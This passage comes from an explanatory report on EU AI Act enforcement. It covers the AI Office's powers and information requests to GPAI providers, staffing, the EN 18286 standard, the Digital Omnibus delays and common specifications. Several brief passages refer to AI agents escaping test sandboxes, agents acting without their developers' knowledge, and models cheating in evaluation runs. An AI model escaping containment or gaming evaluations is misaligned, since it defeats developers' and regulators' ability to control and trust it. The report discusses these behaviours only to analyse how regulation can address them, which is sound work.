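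### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Four articles give the Commission its powers over GPAI providers, and the AI Office uses them on its behalf.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong answers |
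| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Request changes, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For measures to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

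Providers can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The 7% maximum that the New York Times mentions applies to banned AI practices, not to GPAI models.

Under Article 93, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the representatives of foreign providers, but not with Article 55, which includes the testing duties. If a company tests its models badly, the Commission therefore has to evaluate a model and find a serious concern before it can request specific measures to reduce the risk. It can instead try to fine the company for breaching Article 55, and the threat of a fine may be enough to produce better tests.

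A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding. This is probably the quickest way to make a detailed testing requirement legally binding on a single company. For example, the Commission could accept a commitment to have outsiders check a sandbox before each cyber evaluation.

The Commission also needed rules of procedure for using these powers. They took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power to fine began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover how a provider must give technical access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

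The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue suits a regulator that is still learning what good testing looks like but, as with the Signatory Taskforce, outsiders cannot see what the AI Office has asked for or whether a company agreed.

### The first requests for information

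The AI Office first used Article 91 in late August, and the best available date is 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, gives that date. The Commission does not appear to have published the date itself. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because MLex had already reported the requests on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman, in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which probably explains the error.

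More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about twenty got questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

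According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety questions concentrate on how companies protect models against theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The question about recommendations is useful because a company can hire an excellent evaluator, receive a list of problems and release the model anyway, and the AI Office would not learn this just from knowing that an evaluation took place.

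Virkkunen also said that the AI Office had sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, because models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes more expertise and time. The guidance is the closest the AI Office has come to setting out its current view of good evaluation practice, and issuing it took much less time than revising the Code would have. But it does not appear to be public, so independent researchers cannot check whether it goes beyond Appendix 3.

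In Lisbon in November, she went further and told four Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts to test them. Article 55 does not mention external experts, and the Code's requirement to use them covers only signatories. If the AI Office applies her reading to a company outside the Code, it will be treating external testing as part of the state of the art that Article 55 demands. That interpretation is reasonable and would raise the standard for non-signatories without changing the Act's text, but companies could challenge it in court.

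The November meeting led to the main follow-up so far. All the companies had answered the August questions, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On Friday 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked how the companies had changed their practices since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

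According to some October coverage, the August requests already concerned the two companies' incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, also reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen's account suggests that the first requests were more general and that the detailed questions came in November.

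The question about Europe is probably the most important legally, because if the Commission's power over the testing phase depends on an effect on the internal market, the Commission needs to know where the damage occurred.

Virkkunen said the Commission asked the new questions because it still lacked a full picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings or fined any GPAI provider.

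### The dispute over pace and staff

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, has made the most pointed criticism of the Commission's speed from within Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's own party. According to Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*, he told Politico in September that the Commission's whole way of working was unsuited to such rapid change. He also said that the application of the Act was not where he wanted it to be, and criticised the Commission for neglecting liability.

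Virkkunen defends the AI Office by saying that enforcement has started and is following the normal order of steps. She told an AI summit in Dublin in October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. In Lisbon she said that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. She also argues that countries that now refuse to regulate AI will soon change their minds, because serious incidents are likely without guardrails.

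The dates support each of them in part. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining the power to do so, which is fast for a new regulator. But it did not ask OpenAI detailed questions about the Hugging Face attack until 113 days after the attack became public, long after OpenAI and METR had published their own investigations. The Act did not require it to wait for the answers to its general questions first.

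Staffing explains some of this. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in late July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 working on regulation and compliance. The New York Times reported about 40 people in the safety unit, and AFP put the whole office at around 125 in October. If the safety team alone handled the ten or so companies that received safety questions, it would have fewer than four people for each. The team also has to follow research on evaluation and prepare to test models itself.

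Voss's article *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) called for the AI Office to have more than 200 staff, when it had about 85. The office has grown since, but in May 2026 he and four other members of Parliament warned the Commission that its resources did not match its tasks. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, without fixing a number. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising GPAI models alone.

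Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, thinks the existing staff should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027. Focusing 38 people on those companies seems better than spreading them across every provider.

### What enforcement can change without a new text

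Enforcement can improve testing practice under the Code's present wording, and there are signs that it has begun to. A company that has to tell a regulator what it did with an evaluator's recommendations has a reason to act on them, even if no measure in the Code specifies how. The AI Office can also compare answers from about ten companies, which nobody outside it can do. If eight of them give evaluators three weeks and two give them three days, the AI Office can ask those two why.

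In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside teams that have permissions close to those of its internal risk staff and can publish what they find. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU had already written much of his wider proposal into law. The commitment still goes beyond the Code, which gives evaluators no clear right to a company's records of internal use. If embedded evaluation works, the AI Office could argue that it has become part of the state of the art and expect it from other developers. The Office would have to persuade those developers, or a court, that one company's practice is enough to change the standard.

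The AI Office could rely less on companies' own accounts if it tested models itself. In September the Commission was building secure environments for such tests and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission could then use its own harness and elicitation methods when it doubted a result. The environments would need very good containment, since a model breaking out of a Commission test would be at least as embarrassing as one breaking out of an OpenAI test.

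The Commission also needs access to the models. After US export control orders, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. Article 101 allows fines for refusing access, but a fine is a poor remedy when a company is obeying an order from its own government. If the company decides not to sell the model in the EU, the AI Office can do much less, even if the company already uses the model to run agents internally.

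Political pressure also affects how far the Commission will go. The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. Companies can presumably see this too, which weakens any threat of a fine.

Containment is the hardest gap to fill through enforcement. The AI Office could argue that Article 55 already requires a company to keep a dangerous test isolated, because an escaped agent is a systemic risk that stems from development. It would probably win against a company that had ignored clear warnings. Its case would be much weaker against one whose agent unexpectedly escaped a reasonable sandbox, because no EU text defines how strong a sandbox has to be and a fine requires at least negligence. The Office could issue guidelines on containment, as it did on external evaluation, but companies could still dispute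 whether the Act applies to the test at all. Only an amendment to Article 2(8) or a ruling by the Court of Justice could settle that.

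## Harmonised standards: how they are made and why they are late

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail, such as how strong a sandbox has to be, to harmonised standards written by standards committees. The AI Act follows this model for high-risk systems. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but only one, on how a company organises its quality control, had legal effect by early December 2026. The standards on testing an AI system's accuracy and robustness have yet to take effect.

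Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. This presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Because the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, a company that fully follows the quality-management standard still has to show by other means that its CV sorter meets the Act's accuracy requirement.

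### One standard from request to legal effect

The quality-management standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), began with a formal request from the Commission, M/593. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), a committee on AI that they had set up in June 2021.

A working group on operational aspects drafted EN 18286. The group's convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms in standard-setting. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. The observers explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

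Once a draft is mature, it goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested. The enquiry for EN 18286 began on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the planned date, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*. The experts then deal with the comments, and the national bodies vote. A later iTeh Standards entry, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 11 June 2026 as the date the vote closed. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

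The Commission then assesses the standard. It can hire outside consultants, but for the AI Act it relies on its own staff, with help from the Joint Research Centre. They use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU legislation without reinterpreting it. Its wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The checklist also says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that last criterion badly because it covers how a company manages quality, but so does Article 17, the requirement it supports, and the Commission accepted the standard.

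The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 through an implementing decision, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm bulletin dated 2 December, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard supporting the Act. Parliament or a member state can still object formally if it thinks the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

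| Stage for EN 18286 | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | May 2023 | 30 October 2025 | About 29 months |
| Public enquiry, revision and vote | 30 October 2025 | 11 June 2026 | Just over 7 months |
| Adoption | 11 June 2026 | 12 July 2026 | 1 month |
| Assessment and citation | 12 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for, among other things, testing a system before, during and after its development. EN 18286 helps a company set up such procedures and gives an auditor something to check them against. But a company with excellent procedures can still run poor tests, and the standards meant to improve the tests are among those still missing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the standard's publication on 30 July, therefore overstates its effect in claiming that it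 "changes everything".

### A timetable that kept moving

The original deadline for all the standards was April 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a CEN-CENELEC presentation that the Council of the EU circulated to national delegations, reports that the Commission replaced its first request for standards with a new one in the second quarter of 2025 and gave CEN and CENELEC until August 2026.

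The new deadline was too tight from the start because the high-risk rules were due to begin that same month. The Commission would have had no time to assess a standard delivered at the deadline before companies needed it. The presentation, from September 2025, also projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so CEN and CENELEC were already warning governments that they might miss a deadline set only a few months earlier.

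In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, aiming to deliver the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. The main measure allows them to publish a draft directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without a separate formal vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, which summarises their notice.

EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote anyway, but it was still published six months earlier than the end of January 2027, the date the catalogue forecast when its enquiry opened. It also met the revised deadline of August 2026, which none of the other standards appears to have done.

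The most recent public forecast for the other standards seems to date from around January 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several were expected only by April 2027, though that may have changed since. If they arrive then and the Commission needs three months for each, as it did for EN 18286, the references would appear in July 2027. Companies would have less than five months before the first high-risk duties start on the postponed date of 2 December 2027.

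The request covers ten subjects, which Longterm Wiki lists from the Commission's page on AI standards. JTC 21 has spread them over a smaller number of main standards, plus more specialised ones on datasets, bias and computer vision.

| Subject of the request | Article of the Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | AI risk management |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | Separate standards on datasets and bias |
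| Record-keeping, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | AI trustworthiness framework |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework, plus one on computer vision |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, in effect since October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework |

EN 18286 took effect about seventeen and a half months after the first deadline. By early December 2026, the standards for the other nine subjects were about nineteen months past that deadline, and the delay is still growing.

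### Why the drafting took so long

The public enquiry on EN 18286 began about 29 months into the 41 months between the request and the standard's citation. Faster voting and assessment can shorten only the final year, so drafting must explain most of the delay.

The standards are late partly because the experts started before the law was finished. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before Parliament and Council had agreed on the Act. The final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief on what the Commission expected from the standards, came out after the final text, more than a year after the request. Asking early was sensible, because waiting for the final law would have delayed the standards further, but the drafters had to work on some requirements whose wording could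 still change.

The subjects are also hard to standardise. Many product standards record methods that engineers already use, such as tests of how much weight a ladder can carry, but several of the AI subjects have no agreed method. CEN and CENELEC told the Council that the AI standards are the first of their kind and highly complex.

Bias is a good example. Suppose a company uses a CV sorter on 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 are qualified. It shortlists 500 people from group A, 400 of them qualified, and 200 from group B, 160 of them qualified. In each group, the sorter shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of the people it shortlists are qualified. By both measures it treats the groups equally. But it shortlists 100 of the 500 unqualified applicants from group A and 40 of the 800 from group B, so an unqualified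 applicant has a 20% chance of being shortlisted in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

In general, if *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *s* the share of qualified applicants the sorter shortlists and *v* the share of shortlisted people who are qualified, the share of unqualified applicants who get through is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

If *p* differs between the groups, a sorter that makes mistakes cannot give both groups the same *s*, *v* and *f*. Better engineering can make the gap smaller, but somebody has to choose which measure matters most. A standards committee is an odd body to make that choice, but the Commission's checklist requires the standard to settle it, because the wording must not leave room for arbitrary choices.

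In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Ideally, such problems would be settled long before a final draft, so the standards still had a long way to go.

Using existing international standards could have saved time, but the Commission found the most obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and the Commission found that its overall objective and its idea of risk differ from the Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm, and the Act is mainly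 concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

A bank whose loan model wrongly rejects some good applicants from one district may lose little money and record this as a minor risk, even though it may be serious discrimination against those applicants. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standard, and a company cannot use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to claim the Act's presumption of conformity.

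Consensus also takes time. JTC 21 includes large and small companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs from more than 20 countries, and they have to agree on the content. CEN and CENELEC have asked the national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus, which suggests that many comments had fallen short of this. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice finished much sooner, partly because they could decide the text themselves. But the legal effect of a harmonised standard is a good reason to require wide agreement.

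Another problem was that interest in AI brought many experts to the committee who had never drafted a standard and had to learn how. CEN and CENELEC do not employ these experts, who usually do the work alongside another job. The two organisations say they have shortened administrative steps, added resources and asked the national bodies to support the newcomers.

Court judgments have added legal checks. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials in Ireland, the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because following them has legal effects. It held that the Commission must monitor their development in detail and check the final drafts before publishing references to them. The Commission responded with new internal guidance and a revised template for requests, and began publishing references in the section of the Official Journal reserved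 for legislation.

It is hard to tell how much time these checks add. The final assessment of EN 18286 took three months at most, a small part of the total. The checks probably add more time earlier, because a committee that knows the Commission may reject its standard has to keep rewriting until the text is precise enough. The Commission argues that its observers save time by catching imprecise text early, and says that rejections and further revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants.

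In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that have legal effects. The ruling affects organisations that sell copies of their standards. There is little evidence that it has slowed the AI standards, and so far it has mainly affected a dispute over how open the drafting should be.

The unsettled science and the need for consensus probably explain most of the delay, and each makes the other worse. A committee can agree quickly on a method that everybody already uses, but without one it has to debate technical and political questions at the same time.

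### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* summarises the concerns: the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards, they do not publish minutes, and the group believes the interests involved are unbalanced.

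The campaigners base their legal argument on the two judgments. They say that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the people who write them should be expected to be as open as other lawmakers. They want the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and publish minutes and working documents. They also want rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

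The Commission rejected most of this in its reply of 12 February 2026. Its main legal argument was that a draft has no legal effects until the Commission cites the standard, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover minutes or working papers. It added that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

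That last argument is a good reason not to import the expert-group rules, but it doesn't answer the request for disclosure, because an engineer from a large AI company could name her employer and stay on the committee. The point about legal effects is stronger, although it means the public can see who shaped a rule, if at all, only after the rule has become very hard to change.

Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate the work, but the Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The survey results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The category of "independents" could also include consultants who work for industry, which is why the complaint asks for their clients' names.

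The Commission told the campaigners that it does not receive agendas and minutes directly and holds no documents that show the experts' affiliations. It also said that five AI Office officials have access to the JTC 21 folders on the platform. The folders identify each expert only by the national body that appointed them, so the Commission may well be right about affiliations, but it is less clear why it could not obtain the minutes.

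Some evidence suggests that groups outside industry have influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But these groups have limited money. The EU gives the trade unions an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, which has to cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. A 2025 evaluation by the Commission found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among the main obstacles for such groups.

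Anjinho replied to the Commission's answer in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter signed on 30 April. She pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

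On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's proposals do not bind the Commission, but EU institutions usually have to explain publicly why they refuse one.

More openness would not necessarily slow the work down. Publishing affiliations and minutes takes little time and would show outsiders which subjects are stuck and who disagrees. Strict rules on balance might cause more delay, because the committee would have to find more civil society experts with time to take part.

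### No standard for testing GPAI models

Article 40 also provides for harmonised standards on the duties of GPAI providers, including the Article 55 duty to evaluate models, but as of early December 2026 the Commission still does not appear to have requested any. Its 2023 request came before lawmakers added the GPAI chapter, and the title of the 2025 replacement limits it to high-risk systems. The Commission's FAQ likewise describes only standards for high-risk requirements. The Code therefore still serves in place of GPAI standards.

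The high-risk standards will not help much with dangerous capabilities, even when they are finished. A standard on accuracy covers how well a system does its intended job, not whether a language model can help someone break into a computer network. The cybersecurity standard does not cover this either, because Article 15 is about protecting an AI system from attack, and the worry with the most capable models is that they will attack other systems.

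A standard on GPAI evaluation would have two advantages. Meta could follow it without signing anything, and researchers and civil society groups, who have no seat in the Signatory Taskforce, could comment on it at the enquiry stage.

But it would be slow. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the standard took as long as EN 18286, it would take effect around June 2030.

The Commission's checklist is a further obstacle, because much of what makes Appendix 3 of the Code useful would fail it. The appendix's open-ended references to the state of the art leave choices that a standard must not leave open, and its expectations about evaluators' skills, time and computing power concern the company rather than the product. The Commission might apply the checklist flexibly, as it must have done for EN 18286. Otherwise, the committee would have to write specific, reproducible tests, and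 developers have recently been exhausting such tests within a year or two.

A narrower standard could avoid most of these problems by covering how companies run and record evaluations, and leaving the choice of tests to the Code. It could require a company to report the harness used for every score, how many attempts it allowed the model, and how it counted runs in which the model cheated. It could also set minimum requirements for isolating a test environment. These practices change more slowly than the tests, and many of them are easy for an outsider to verify.

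Even a narrow standard could go out of date, and companies that still followed it would keep the presumption of conformity. The Commission could restrict or withdraw the reference, but it would have to show that a standard it had approved was no longer good enough.

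## Postponing the high-risk rules: the Digital Omnibus and the back-up routes

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready. If standards are late, the Act lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as common specifications. The Commission instead asked Parliament and the Council to postpone the start date, and the new dates became law six days before the old one.

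### A start date that depended on the standards

Article 113 of the Act sets the date each part starts to apply. In the 2024 text, the general date of 2 August 2026 covered AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs or deciding on loans. High-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, had until 2 August 2027. Some law-firm summaries get these dates wrong, perhaps because recital 40 of the Omnibus mentions only 2 August 2026.

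The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would have replaced these dates with a start date that depended on a Commission decision. The decision would have confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, which could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The rules would have started six months after the decision for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products. If the decision came late or never came, they would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

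If *D* is the date of the decision, the two start dates would have been

listed uses: the earlier of *D* + 6 months and 2 December 2027

products: the earlier of *D* + 12 months and 2 August 2028

The decision could therefore have brought the rules for listed uses forward only if the Commission had adopted it before 2 June 2027. If the Commission had waited for the missing standards, which it might cite around July 2027, the decision would not have changed the date for listed uses and would have brought the product rules forward by a few weeks at most.

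The trigger would have mattered mainly if the Commission had decided that guidelines and a few standards were enough. The proposal did not define "adequate", and it gave Parliament and the Council no say in the decision.

The idea behind the trigger was reasonable, since companies can accept a duty more easily once they can find out how to meet it. But they would have had as little as six months' notice. A bank choosing loan software in early 2027 could not have known whether the rules would apply that summer or in December. Companies with experts on the standards committee would also have had a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay, up to the final date, would have postponed their duties. There is no evidence that any company planned to do this.

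The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options to compare. This argument is hard to accept for the start date, because fixed dates were an obvious alternative, and Parliament and the Council chose them.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

The ordinary legislative procedure can take three readings, but the institutions settled the Omnibus at first reading, after informal talks.

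| Step | Date | Days after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its own amendments | 26 March 2026 | 127 |
| Council undertakes by letter to accept the agreed text | 13 May 2026 | 175 |
| Parliament votes for the agreed text | 16 June 2026 | 209 |
| Council approves it | 29 June 2026 | 222 |
| Signature | 8 July 2026 | 231 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 250 |

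The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records a late attempt to reopen the deal. Two right-wing groups, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, tabled 14 further amendments, which Parliament would have voted on only if it had first accepted a procedural motion from the Patriots. Parliament adopted only the compromise text.

Parliament and the Council made the law enter into force on the third day after publication rather than the usual twentieth. With the usual interval, it would have entered into force on 13 August, and the high-risk rules would have applied for eleven days before the postponement took effect.

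The adopted text has no trigger and sets fixed dates instead. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, their requirements and the duties of the companies involved, will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of twelve months.

Parliament and the Council gave no explicit reason for dropping the trigger. In recital 40, they kept the Commission's reasons for postponing almost word for word: standards, common specifications and guidance were late, national authorities were not in place, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. They replaced the passage on the trigger with a call for the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time", to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. The Council's note on the vote records the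 negotiators' steps but not their reasons.

Legal certainty is a good reason for fixed dates, but avoiding further delays is a weaker one, because the Commission's proposal already had final dates and the adopted dates are the same. Companies were therefore guaranteed the longest postponement that the proposal allowed. Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to start the rules earlier, which also removed the disputes that would probably have followed over whether its support was "adequate".

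*The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses from the legal directory Legal 500, concludes that companies should not count on another extension, since the dates no longer depend on the standards.

Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission on several other points. The Commission had proposed to drop the requirement that companies register systems they had judged not to be high-risk despite their sensitive use, but the final text keeps a simpler registration. They also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

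They also made more use of delegated acts, this time with deadlines. The delegated act on overlaps with other product law is due by 2 August 2027. AI in machinery will mostly fall under the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. They set no deadline for using the power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

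### Duties that kept their dates

People often describe the Omnibus as a postponement of the AI Act, but most of the duties outside the high-risk chapter already apply.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| GPAI providers' duties, including model evaluation under Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 |
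| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

The marking duty is a partial exception, because providers of existing systems got four extra months. The Commission had proposed six.

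The GPAI duties did not need to wait for standards because the Code of Practice was already available, but the Omnibus postponed the testing duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

The Act already requires OpenAI to evaluate whether a model could help with a cyberattack, but because of the postponement, until December 2027 a company that builds a CV sorter on the same model does not have to test whether the sorter is accurate.

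For some systems the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus ties this exemption to the new dates, and recital 39 extends it to every further unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a CV sorter in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems sold only to private companies have no deadline.

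A company that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would improve the system. But few AI products stay the same for long, so many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon.

### Common specifications, the back-up the Commission did not use

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications. They create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They can cover the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. They can also cover the duties of GPAI providers.

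The Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has asked the European standards organisations for a standard and the request has failed. A request fails if no organisation accepts it, or if the standards miss the deadline, do too little to protect fundamental rights or do not comply with the request. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the requirement, and the Commission must not expect to publish one "within a reasonable period".

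The Commission must first tell the member states' standards committee that it considers these conditions met. It consults the Act's advisory forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia, and then adopts an implementing act under the examination procedure. Once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the matching parts of the common specifications.

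Providers do not have to follow common specifications, but one that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Common specifications are therefore somewhat more binding than harmonised standards, which a provider can ignore without having to match them.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications under the Act, or to have explained in public why not. Article 41 suggests part of the reason. After CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, the Commission gave them until August 2026, and until then it would have found it hard to justify stepping in on the ground that the standards were late.

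Since August 2026, the condition on missed deadlines has probably been met for every subject except quality management. The Commission would still have to argue that it does not expect to cite the missing standards within a reasonable period. This would be difficult because several of them are due by April 2027, although the Act does not define "reasonable" and the forecast has slipped before.

There are practical reasons too. The Commission would have to settle the same open questions as the standards committee, including which measure of bias should count, without a Europe-wide committee to share the responsibility. Many of the officials best placed to write the specifications are already assessing the draft standards. If the standards arrived on time, the Commission would have to repeal the specifications a few months after writing them, and companies might have to adapt twice.

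Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), a government agency, also criticises common specifications. In *Common Specifications*, it warns that unresolved copyright questions could limit public access to the specifications and their compatibility with international rules. It thinks the Commission's plan to allow common specifications under more EU product laws before reforming standard-setting could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The paper is about EU product law in general, but the same concerns apply to AI companies that sell worldwide and would rather follow one international standard than a separate European text.

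The Commission has relied on guidelines instead. With the proposal, it announced several, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements, quality management for small companies, and monitoring after a product's release. Guidelines are easier to write and revise, but a company that follows them gets no presumption of conformity.

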